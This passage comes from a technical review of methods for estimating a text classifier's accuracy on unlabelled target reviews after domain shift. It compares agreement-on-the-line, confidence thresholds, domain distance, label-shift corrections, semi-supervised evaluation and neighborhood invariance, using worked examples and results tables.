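The line through the three pairs has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2, after rounding. ALine-S therefore predicts target accuracies of 85.6% for A, 83.0% for B and 80.4% for C. ALine-D predicts 87.3%, 80.1% and 81.4%, placing B below C because B agrees with each of the other two classifiers less than the line predicts.

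ALine-D can therefore give different forecasts for classifiers with equal source accuracy, which ALine-S can't do. However, the main published forecast errors are averages over sets of models that differ widely in accuracy, so they don't show whether ALine-D correctly ranks classifiers with equal source accuracy.

On the eight image targets where the accuracy line fitted well, ALine-D had mean absolute errors between 0.27 and 3.93 points and was at least as accurate as ALine-S on every target. Its largest error among these eight was on CIFAR-10.2. Of the six targets tested for a difference between the two slopes, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a significant one. On tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where the line fitted poorly, the errors were 5.47 and 4.95 points.

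The paper's one experiment on text used 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on Amazon product reviews. The models had to find answers within the reviews, not judge their sentiment. With performance measured by F1, R-squared for agreement was 0.94 and ALine-D had a mean error of 2.8 points.

### Fine-tuned language models

Most of the image models in Baek and colleagues' experiments had trained for many passes through the data. Language models usually need only brief fine-tuning, and runs that start from the same pretrained weights may make many of the same errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether the method still works for such models. It compared three ways of making a set of classifiers diverse:

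- giving the output layer different random starting weights;
- showing the training examples in a different order;
- training each classifier on a different random part of the data, usually 10%.

Each experiment varied the length of training to produce a range of source accuracies, and otherwise varied only one of these. The text tasks were natural language inference, with MNLI as the source, and question answering, with the Wikipedia-based dataset SQuAD as the source; they did not include sentiment.

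The table gives ALine-D's mean absolute percentage error, which measures each error relative to the true score. If the true accuracy is 80%, a 10% error is 8 percentage points. SNLI is another inference dataset, based on descriptions of photographs. "Frozen" means only the output layer was trained.

| Model | Target | Random output layer (%) | Data order (%) | Part of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
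| GPT2-Medium | Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT2-Medium | Questions on Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-125M | Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | Questions on Reddit posts | 5.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| BERT | Questions on Amazon reviews | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| BERT | Questions on Reddit posts | 8.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| OPT-125M | SNLI | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
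| OPT-125M, frozen | SNLI | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT2-Medium, frozen | SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Random output layers gave the smallest error in eight of the nine rows. With the other two methods, agreement usually fell too little from source to target, so the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal where the two are equal. A plausible explanation is that runs with different starting weights differ more in how they use the pretrained features than runs with the same starting weights. The study has no theory to explain the effect.

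The paper concludes that only random output layers reliably make the lines match, but its results are less clear. For BERT, random output layers had a small advantage over changing the data order, and for the frozen GPT2-Medium, training on different parts of the data worked slightly better. All three methods also worked when the models generated answers instead of selecting words from the passage, although these models had no new output layer, so the study randomized other added weights.

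A second set of experiments combined different pretrained models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. They all lay close to the same accuracy line, although models pretrained on different text could have followed different lines, as image models sometimes do. The study used these models with random output layers to compare ALine with simpler methods. "Agreement alone" uses a pair's agreement as the forecast of its average accuracy. ATC, average confidence and DOC-Feat use the classifier's confidence, as the next section explains. The figures are again mean absolute percentage errors.

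| Target | ALine-S | ALine-D | Agreement alone | Average confidence | ATC | DOC-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 4.9 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 7.3 |
| Reddit questions | 3.5 | 3.6 | 26.6 | 30.9 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| New York Times questions | 1.8 | 1.6 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| New Wikipedia questions | 6.6 | 6.3 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
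| SNLI | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

ALine did much better than most of the other methods on question answering, though part of this comparison is uneven because the confidence methods had to forecast exact matches instead of F1. The last two rows are more relevant to a developer of review classifiers because they show classification. There, ALine-S was only slightly better than agreement alone, and ALine-D was no better. Performance on the other MNLI genres was also close to source performance, so a forecast of no change would have done well.

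### Errors that all classifiers share

Agreement between classifiers can't reveal an error that they all make. For example, the BERT runs on MNLI had a mean accuracy of 1% on passive sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails. With two possible labels, such low accuracy means the runs agreed with each other on about 98% of these sentences. On MNLI, their agreement was 93.1% and their mean accuracy was about 84%. With these figures and a slope of 1, the ALine-D equation gives a predicted accuracy of about 94% on the passive sentences.

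ALine-D can also rank classifiers in the wrong order when most of them share an error. On sentences with subject and object swapped, the runs averaged 19% accuracy and the best scored 66%. If errors were otherwise unrelated, the best run would agree with an average run on about 40% of sentences, while a run that got every sentence wrong would agree with the average run on 81%. ALine-D would therefore estimate a lower accuracy for the best run than for the run that got everything wrong.

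Challenge sets are extreme cases, but a change in labelling rules can have the same effect on ordinary reviews. If the target's annotators used the opposite label for a random tenth of the reviews, a classifier that would have scored 85.6% would score 78.5%. The text is the same, so the classifiers' answers, their agreement and the ALine forecast would not change. This is concept shift, and no method that uses only unlabelled target text can detect it without a further assumption. "Neutral" has different meanings in the BOSS datasets, which creates this problem for classifiers trained on Amazon reviews.

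An uneven mix of labels can also raise agreement. Two classifiers that ignore the text and each label a random 95% of reviews positive will agree on 90.5% of them on average. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies the accuracy line for tabular data, also compares models by macro F1 because accuracy may not be sensitive enough to such imbalances.

### Weak agreement and single classifiers

A developer can calculate R-squared for the agreement line without target labels and reject the forecast if the fit is poor. The foundation-model study used a cut-off of 0.95 and listed twelve image targets below it. ATC had a smaller error than both ALine methods on ten of them. On one set of blurred images, R-squared was 0.93 and ALine-D had an error of 66%, yet the earlier question-answering experiment had an R-squared of 0.94 and an error of only 2.8 points. The check can warn of a bad forecast,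 but it doesn't measure how large the error will be, and it can't detect errors that all the classifiers share.

Agreement can't be measured with only one classifier, so Baek and colleagues suggest saving copies of it at several points during training and measuring the agreement between them. In two experiments on images, this gave mean errors of 2.19 and 3.61 points. It may work less well for a fine-tuned text classifier, because all the copies share the same initial output-layer weights. Training a few more classifiers, each with a newly initialized output layer, is safer. These classifiers should also vary in source accuracy, since pairs with nearly equal agreement give little information about the slope.

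These methods are harder to apply to prompted language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports only a weak relation between source and target performance, and between source and target agreement, for checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model used without fine-tuning. A zero-shot model also has no source domain in the usual sense, so there is less reason to expect its accuracies to follow the same line as those of fine-tuned classifiers.

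### Later tests

Recent work has added little evidence on sentiment. One theory of agreement assumes that classifiers are well calibrated, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) examined whether agreement needs this by comparing two image datasets. Calibration was much worse on the cell-image dataset, but agreement ranked accuracies better there, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.926 on the other dataset. Poor calibration alone is therefore not enough reason to reject agreement as a way of ranking models, at least for images.

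*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) tests accuracy forecasts on Amazon-WILDS reviews, but its main comparison includes no agreement-based method. No test of ALine on sentiment classifiers moved between product categories appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need little new data. A researcher could fine-tune several models with different output layers on book reviews, calculate their agreement on appliance reviews, and compare ALine's forecasts with accuracies based on the star ratings. Including several runs with almost equal source accuracy would also show whether ALine-D can be used to choose between them.

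## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled reviews

Agreement-based forecasts need several classifiers, but other methods can forecast a single classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target reviews. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tested several of these methods on 21 sets of Amazon reviews, plus one each from Yelp and IMDb. They counted reviews with one to three stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For each of the 23 domains, they trained LSTM networks on 10,000 reviews and tested the best one on 1,000 reviews from every other domain, which gave 506 pairs of source and target. A few pairs probably involve almost no shift, because Elsahar and Gallé list two sets of book reviews and two of e-book reviews.

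One method forecasts a classifier's source drop on a new domain from a signal that needs no target labels, such as how far the classifier's confidence falls. It fits a straight line relating that signal to the classifier's actual drops on other domains, then uses the line to predict the drop from the signal measured on the new domain. Fitting the line requires labelled test reviews from the other domains.

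### Domain distance, confidence and reverse classification

The distance signal is the proxy A-distance, which Elsahar and Gallé scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 when a domain classifier can't distinguish source text from target text, and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

A domain classifier can separate appliance reviews from book reviews by the word "blender", which has little to do with sentiment. The distance also doesn't depend on the sentiment classifier whose accuracy is being estimated. Elsahar and Gallé therefore tried a second version, in which the domain classifier is given only the sentiment classifier's internal representation of each review. If the sentiment classifier has learned to ignore product names, those names should no longer add to the distance.

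A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The confidence signal is its average confidence on source reviews minus its average confidence on target reviews. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Elsahar and Gallé also tried correcting the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores for positive and negative are 3 and 0, the probability of positive is 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2, but the label stays the same. They chose T using labelled source reviews.

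Reverse classification accuracy takes more work:

1. Train a classifier on labelled book reviews and use it to label appliance reviews.
2. Train a new classifier on the appliance reviews with those labels.
3. Test both classifiers on held-out book reviews and subtract the new one's accuracy from the original's.

If the original scores 90% and the new one 84%, the signal is 6 points. Some of this loss would occur even without domain shift, since the new classifier learns from imperfect labels. A corrected version therefore replaces the original in step 3 with a classifier trained on book reviews that the original has labelled. If that classifier scores 88%, the corrected signal is 4 points. Both versions can miss errors on appliance reviews because the final test uses only source text. If the original associates a word that appears only in appliance reviews with the wrong label, the new classifier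 can learn the same mistake and still do well on books.

The table gives the errors in the forecast source drop, in percentage points. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Signal | Mean absolute error | Largest error | Mean absolute error with domain tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average drop on other domains) | 5.20 | 12.77 | 4.35 |
| Distance between texts | 2.51 | 8.16 | 4.35 |
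| Distance between internal representations | 2.15 | 4.64 | 4.60 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 | 8.86 | 2.88 |
| Fall in confidence after temperature scaling | 2.67 | 8.13 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 | 7.17 | 3.63 |
| Reverse classification accuracy, corrected | 2.92 | 7.42 | 3.67 |
| All signals together | 2.22 | 5.02 | 3.02 |

Every signal reduced the mean error by more than 40%. The distance between internal representations reduced it most, and adding the other signals didn't reduce it further. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, since chance alone would produce a mean error of 0.8 to 0.9 points in a test set of 1,000 reviews at accuracies between 85% and 90%.

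In the second experiment, Elsahar and Gallé added one tag to the start of every source review and a different one to every target review. The tags are unrelated to sentiment but make the domains trivial to tell apart. The distance between texts was therefore 1 for every pair, so the fitted line could only predict the average drop. The distance between internal representations did no better overall, although it was less affected in deeper networks, whose upper layers seem to discard the tag. The confidence signals were the least affected. Real reviews can contain similar markers, such as a website's standard phrases, and a developer should remove these before measuring distance.

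Elsahar and Gallé considered the forecasts acceptable with as few as three labelled domains. Star ratings make such labels easy to find for reviews, but a developer who wants to classify customer emails may have none. The experiment also did not test whether the signals can help choose between classifiers, because it used only one classifier per source domain. The distance between texts is the same for every classifier with the same source and target, so it cannot rank them.

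### ATC, DoC and LEAP

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) compared three newer methods that don't need labelled reviews from other domains: average thresholded confidence (ATC), difference of confidences (DoC) and linear equation-based accuracy prediction (LEAP).

ATC uses labelled source reviews to choose a confidence threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of source reviews above it equals the classifier's source accuracy. The share of target reviews above the same threshold is then the forecast of target accuracy. Here is an invented example with ten validation reviews from the source and ten reviews from the target:

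| Confidence on source review | Label correct? | Confidence on target review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | Yes | 0.96 |
| 0.97 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | No | 0.88 |
| 0.93 | Yes | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.69 |
| 0.78 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 0.66 | No | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.52 |

The classifier is right on eight of the ten source reviews, so the threshold must have eight of them above it, such as 0.70. Six target reviews are above 0.70, so ATC forecasts a target accuracy of 60%. Ten validation reviews are far too few in practice, because any threshold between 0.66 and 0.78 fits them equally well, and the forecast ranges from 50% to 70% depending on which one the developer picks.

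DoC uses the same fall in average confidence that Elsahar and Gallé use. In the example, average confidence falls 8.3 points, from 85.6% to 77.3%. Assuming that accuracy falls by the same amount gives a forecast of 80 − 8.3 = 71.7%. The full method replaces this assumption with a regression that predicts accuracy from the difference in confidence, fitted on many samples drawn from the validation data. Ideally, these samples imitate the expected shift, but in the review experiments Moreo could draw them only from the source domain, so the regression was fitted without examples of a real domain shift.

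LEAP assumes label shift, meaning that only the share of positive reviews changes. The classifier should then recognize the same share of positive reviews as on the source, and mislabel the same share of negative ones. Suppose it labels 90% of positive source reviews positive and 20% of negative ones. If a share p of target reviews is positive, the classifier will label a share 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of them positive. If it labels 83% of the target reviews positive, p must be 0.9. The forecast accuracy is then

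0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89,

compared with 0.85 on a source with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. LEAP estimates p by a more elaborate method that uses the whole distribution of the classifier's scores. It then solves a set of linear equations for the number of reviews with each combination of true and predicted label.

LEAP can miss a large loss of accuracy if its assumption is wrong. Suppose half the target reviews are positive, but the classifier now correctly labels only 80% of them and mislabels 30% of the negative reviews as positive. It labels 55% of all reviews positive, the same share as on a balanced sample from the source. The equation above therefore gives p = 0.5 and a forecast of 85%, but the true accuracy is 75%.

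### What the methods assume about calibration

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on the target reviews is its average confidence on them. This estimate is correct if the classifier is well calibrated on those reviews. If a calibrated classifier labels 100 reviews with 90% confidence and another 100 with 70% confidence, it gets about 90 of the first group and 70 of the second right. Its accuracy is then about 80%, which matches its average confidence.

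The simple form of DoC relies on a weaker assumption than this, because the classifier can be overconfident as long as it is equally overconfident on both domains. In the invented example, average confidence on the source exceeds accuracy by 5.6 points. If the excess is the same on the target, the forecast of 71.7% is exactly right. If it grows to 15.6 points, true accuracy is 61.7% and the forecast is 10 points too high.

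ATC doesn't need the probabilities to be right. With two labels, temperature scaling changes every confidence but keeps the reviews in the same order, so the threshold moves with them and the forecast stays the same. The forecast is correct if the number of target reviews that the classifier labels wrongly with confidence above the threshold equals the number it labels correctly with confidence below it. These numbers are equal on the source in the example, which has one review of each kind, at 0.95 and 0.55. A word like "unpredictable", which is praise in one domain and criticism in the other, can cause many confident errors on the target, and ATC will then overestimate accuracy.

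LEAP doesn't need calibrated probabilities either, but it needs the scores of positive reviews to have the same distribution in both domains, and likewise for negative reviews.

Calibrating a classifier for an unlabelled target is itself hard. Moreo tested several methods on the review datasets, including two designed for covariate shift, CPCS and TransCal. Both give more weight to source reviews that resemble the target. CPCS identifies these with a domain classifier much like the one used to compute the proxy A-distance. Overall, neither method beat Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the source validation data without using the target. Both did beat it on shifts from Yelp to film reviews, where Platt scaling performed worst.

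### Moving classifiers between IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp

Moreo tested the accuracy forecasts on IMDb, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews by professional critics. In all three datasets, reviews were labelled either positive or negative, in equal numbers. For each pair of datasets, Moreo made 100 test sets of 250 reviews. The share of target reviews rose steadily from zero in the first set to 100% in the last, and the remaining reviews came from the source dataset.

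The table gives the mean absolute error over the 100 test sets, in percentage points. The naive forecast is that accuracy will be the same as on the source validation data. The source drop, calculated from Moreo's accuracy figures, is for a test set containing only target reviews.

| Classifier | Source → target | Source drop | Naive | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDb → Rotten Tomatoes | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
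| BERT | IMDb → Yelp | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes → IMDb | −0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | −0.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| BERT | Yelp → IMDb | 15.9 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| BERT | Yelp → Rotten Tomatoes | 18.7 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb → Rotten Tomatoes | 8.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb → Yelp | −1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
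| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes → IMDb | −3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | −2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DistilBERT | Yelp → IMDb | 13.7 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| DistilBERT | Yelp → Rotten Tomatoes | 19.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa | IMDb → Rotten Tomatoes | 15.3 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa | IMDb → Yelp | −1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | Rotten Tomatoes → IMDb | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
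| RoBERTa | Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | −1.2 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | Yelp → IMDb | 9.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa | Yelp → Rotten Tomatoes | 20.5 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |

ATC beat the naive forecast in all nine cases where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, with an average error of 4.3 points compared with 7.5. It did worse than the naive forecast in all nine cases where accuracy changed by less than 4 points, with an average error of 3.3 points compared with 2.4. DoC also beat the naive forecast in every case in the first group, and its average error in the second was only slightly higher than the naive forecast's, at 2.6 points. A developer who doesn't know whether accuracy has fallen has more to gain than to lose from using either method, and DoC is the safer choice.

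Errors of about 2 points are close to the minimum possible with 250 reviews. BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes is about 69% accurate on both Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. At that accuracy, chance alone would give a mean error of 2.3 points even if the forecast matched the underlying accuracy exactly. The naive forecast's error of 2.4 points is therefore almost entirely sampling noise.

The larger errors would be larger still on a target domain with no source reviews mixed in. When BERT is moved from Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy falls from 88.9% to 70.2%, so the naive forecast is 18.7 points too high on pure target text, twice the forecast's average error of 9.4 points. Moreo reports that no method fully compensated for the larger shifts. If ATC's error rose steadily from the 1.6 points expected by chance on source reviews, its average of 5.8 would mean an error of about 10 points on pure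 target text.

Much of this fall in accuracy has little to do with transfer. BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes scored 68.9% there, slightly less than BERT trained on Yelp, so the target drop is −1.3 points even though the source drop is 18.7. The comparison is uneven because Yelp had far more training reviews, but short extracts from critics are clearly harder for this model. A forecast of target accuracy has to account for this difficulty as well as any failure to transfer. The model's confidence can help with both, since a vague sentence may lower it in any domain.

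LEAP's average error over all 18 cases was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the naive forecast, and Moreo found no significant difference between them. This is expected because the datasets were balanced. The share of positive reviews didn't change, so LEAP had nothing to correct. On ten tabular datasets in which Moreo varied the share of positive examples, LEAP had the best average rank, narrowly ahead of DoC. Product categories can differ in both wording and the share of positive reviews, a combination neither experiment covers.

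Moreo also adapted methods from quantification, the task of estimating the share of positive examples in an unlabelled sample. One adaptation averages the classifier's probabilities separately over the reviews it labels positive and those it labels negative. This amounts to using average confidence as the forecast, so the method relies directly on the classifier's calibration. It did well for RoBERTa, with an error of 2.4 points from Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, but badly for BERT, with an error of 9.1 points from Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb, where accuracy hardly changed.

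These classifiers were weaker than most fine-tuned ones because Moreo trained only the classification head, the layers that turn BERT's output into a label. Moreo's BERT classifier scored 75.1% on IMDb, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues reached 91.8% by fine-tuning the whole network. Full fine-tuning also changes how confident a classifier is, so it might change the ranking of the methods. ODP-Bench found most accuracy estimators weak on natural shifts in images, which gives little reason for optimism about text.

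### Why every forecast needs an assumption

A perfect accuracy estimator could be used to classify reviews perfectly. Given a single review, it would give an accuracy of either 100% or 0%, which reveals the correct label when there are only two. Moreo proves a related result for whole samples. Suppose a perfect estimator shows that a classifier is right on 90% of the 700 reviews it labels positive and 80% of the 300 it labels negative. Then 630 reviews in the first group and 60 in the second are positive, for a total of 690. Estimating accuracy exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the positive reviews exactly.

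No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled text without making an assumption. Suppose a developer has 1,000 target reviews, and 200 of them use an expression that never occurs in the source data. The classifier labels all 200 positive and is right on 720 of the other 800. The classifier's accuracy is then 92% if the expression is praise and 72% if it is criticism. The source data, the target texts and the classifier's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in one of them.

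Even if we assume covariate shift, meaning that a given text has the same label in both domains, we can't learn the labels of texts with this expression from the source, because it contains none. A forecast also needs an assumption about how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar text, such as the balance that ATC requires.

If a developer assumes label shift, accuracy does become predictable from enough data, as long as the classifier predicts "positive" at different rates for positive and negative reviews. The developer can partly check the label-shift assumption. If it holds, the distribution of the classifier's scores on target reviews must be a mixture of its score distributions on positive and negative source reviews. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong, but it can also be wrong when one fits, as the earlier example with 55% of reviews labelled positive shows.

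The choice of assumption affects which methods work well. When Moreo used the methods to estimate the share of positive examples, those that did best under covariate shift were often among the worst under label shift, and vice versa. DoC was an exception, with fairly good results under both.

### The cost of a small labelled sample

The alternative is to label some target reviews. If a developer labels n reviews chosen at random and the true accuracy is a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). The mean absolute error is about 0.8 times as large. For a true accuracy of 85%:

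| Labelled reviews | Standard error (points) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With 200 labels, the mean error is slightly below the 2.15-point error of Elsahar and Gallé's best signal, which required labelled reviews from several other domains. With 50 labels, it is close to the average errors of ATC (3.8 points) and DoC (3.7 points) over Moreo's 18 cases. At half a minute per review, labelling 200 takes under two hours.

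With labels, the developer also knows roughly how wrong the estimate may be, because the table holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, provided the sample is random and the labels follow the rules the developer cares about. ATC's error was under 3 points in some of Moreo's cases and 7 points in another, and the developer can't tell from unlabelled text which case applies. Forecasts from unlabelled text make more sense when labelling is slow or needs an expert, or when a company has hundreds of domains and wants to know which to check first.

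A developer choosing between two classifiers, A and B, can compare them more precisely by labelling only reviews on which they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of reviews and are about equally accurate, labelling 200 random reviews gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points. The classifiers agree on most of those reviews, and labelling these can't affect the difference. With a large supply of unlabelled reviews, the developer can instead label 200 on which the classifiers disagree. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right on each of these reviews. If A is right on a share r of them, its lead over B is 0.10 × (2r − 1), with a standard error of about 0.7 points. This estimate is about three times as precise for the same number of labels, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either classifier.

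### Combining a few labels with unlabelled text

Unlabelled reviews can also improve accuracy estimates based on a small labelled sample. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), which uses the scores of several classifiers on the same texts. SSME models how those scores are distributed for each true label, then alternates between estimating the probability of each label for every unlabelled text and updating the distributions using those probabilities. Texts with known labels keep them throughout.

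Suppose the current estimate is that 60% of reviews are positive, and that a combination of scores is three times as likely for a positive review as for a negative one. The odds that a review with these scores is positive are (0.6 × 3) to 0.4, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. If a classifier labels the review positive, this adds 0.82 to the classifier's expected number of correct labels. Adding these values over all reviews and dividing by the number of reviews gives the estimated accuracy.

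Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records, toxic comments and molecules, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 points for the next best method. An estimate from 20 labels alone has a standard error of 8 points when the true accuracy is 85%. SSME's advantage over using labels alone shrinks as the number of labels grows. The error from labels alone was 5.6 times SSME's with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50, and 1.6 times with 100.

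The gain was also smaller for classifiers built on language models. With 20 labels on natural language inference and news topics, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 2.3, averaged over accuracy and a measure of calibration. Shanmugam and colleagues didn't test review sentiment.

SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. A developer can ensure this by drawing both at random from the target domain, and the difference between source and target then no longer matters directly. Reusing labelled source reviews would break the assumption. SSME also worked better with several classifiers than with one, so it suits a developer who is already comparing candidate classifiers.

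Errors that all the classifiers share remain a risk, as they are for agreement-based forecasts, and only the known labels can reveal them. If every classifier mislabels the same tenth of the reviews, a random sample of 20 reviews with known labels would contain two of these errors on average, but there is a 12% chance that it would contain none. A sample of 200 would contain 20 on average and almost certainly at least one.

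## Predicting transfer from stability under small text changes

Confidence and agreement depend on how classifiers label the unaltered target reviews. Another approach is to alter each review slightly and check whether the classifier's label changes. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, found that classifiers whose labels change less often tend to be more accurate on the target. In the first version of the paper, they called this measure local manifold smoothness. The figures here come from the 2023 revision unless stated otherwise.

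### Neighborhood invariance

To measure the stability of one target review, a researcher makes ten altered copies of it and has the classifier label all eleven versions. The stability of the review is

(number of versions with the most common label) / 11.

The classifier's neighborhood invariance is its average stability over all target reviews. With five possible star ratings, at least three of a review's eleven versions must share a label, so the review's stability lies between 0.27 and 1.

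Suppose a customer gives a blender three stars and writes, "Does the job, but the lid leaks a little." Classifier A gives three stars to the original and seven of the ten altered copies, four stars to two copies and two stars to one. Its stability is 8/11, or 0.73. Classifier B gives two stars to ten of the eleven versions and three stars to the other, so its stability is 0.91. B is more stable, but its two-star prediction is wrong. The measure doesn't use the customer's rating, so it can be informative only as an average over many reviews.

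Ng and colleagues argue that a classifier whose labels stay the same when the text changes slightly is using a simpler rule, and that simpler rules transfer better. They assume that the distribution of texts changes but the labelling rules don't (covariate shift), so their measure can't detect a change in those rules.

They altered the reviews in four ways:

- Masked-word reconstruction, using a method called SSMBA, selects up to 15% of the tokens. It hides most of these, replaces some with random tokens, and has a language model reconstruct the text.
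- Word edits, using EDA, change up to 10% of the tokens by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words.
- Back-translation translates the review into another language and back.
- Random replacement swaps up to 15% of the tokens for random ones.

The changes to the text should leave the correct label unchanged. This is easier to ensure for sentiment than for inference between sentences, where one new word can turn an entailment into a contradiction. But even in a review, changing "leaks a little" to "leaks a lot" could justify a lower rating, and a classifier that correctly changed its label would be scored as less stable.

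The measure takes fairly little computation. In a test with convolutional networks on toy reviews, ranking the classifiers with one altered copy of each review worked almost as well as using 100 copies. Using more target reviews improved the ranking.

### Ten categories of Amazon reviews

Ng and colleagues trained each classifier to predict star ratings on one of ten categories of Amazon reviews and tested it on the other nine. They kept only the classifiers that reached a set training loss, usually at about 99% training accuracy. This left 2,418 convolutional networks and 332 RoBERTa classifiers. The first version of the paper had 1,613 convolutional networks because the team had tried fewer settings.

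The table compares stability with ATC, which forecasts accuracy from the share of target reviews above a confidence threshold.

| Classifiers | Method | R-squared | Mean absolute error (points) | Tau, same training category | Tau, mixed training categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Stability, masked words | 0.662 | 1.93 | 0.677 | 0.689 |
| Convolutional | Stability, word edits | 0.641 | 2.04 | 0.664 | 0.649 |
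| Convolutional | Stability, back-translation | 0.550 | 2.99 | 0.592 | 0.501 |
| Convolutional | Stability, random replacement | 0.409 | 2.64 | 0.544 | 0.554 |
| Convolutional | ATC | 0.761 | 2.46 | 0.517 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa | Stability, masked words | 0.972 | 1.29 | 0.832 | 0.829 |
| RoBERTa | Stability, word edits | 0.968 | 1.45 | 0.830 | 0.810 |
| RoBERTa | Stability, back-translation | 0.961 | 1.47 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
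| RoBERTa | Stability, random replacement | 0.967 | 1.27 | 0.821 | 0.816 |
| RoBERTa | ATC | 0.869 | 2.26 | 0.722 | 0.705 |

For RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same category, stability's tau of 0.832 means that it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly, assuming no ties. ATC ordered about 86% correctly. Part of this gap comes from classifiers trained on Kindle reviews, for which ATC's tau averaged only 0.52. Without them, ATC's tau would rise to about 0.74, still well below stability's.

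The R-squared of 0.972 is probably a squared correlation, which doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were. The first version of the paper calls it "Pearson R²", although the revision calls it the coefficient of determination. None of the 1,080 published values for individual pairs of categories is negative, which also points to a squared correlation. A squared correlation would also explain how ATC could have a higher R-squared than stability for convolutional networks but a larger average error. If so, 0.972 shows that accuracy rose almost in a straight line with stability, and the mean absolute error is the better guide to how accurate the forecasts were.

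### The fitted line

Ng and colleagues predicted accuracy from stability by fitting a line, which required labelled target reviews. A developer who had those reviews could measure a classifier's accuracy directly. If the true accuracy were 70%, measuring it on about 800 labelled reviews would give a mean error of 1.29 points, the same as predicting it from masked-word stability for RoBERTa.

In the first version, Ng and colleagues used ATC's forecasts without a fitted line, so the comparison of errors was unfair. ATC's mean error for RoBERTa was 3.54 points in that version and 2.26 in the revision. The revision describes ATC's forecasts as a score, which suggests that Ng and colleagues now fit a line to them too. The fitted line can't be the only change, because ATC's tau values also differ between the versions, and a rising line doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

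Ranking needs no target labels, so it is the more useful application, and tau is the more relevant result.

### What distinguished the classifiers

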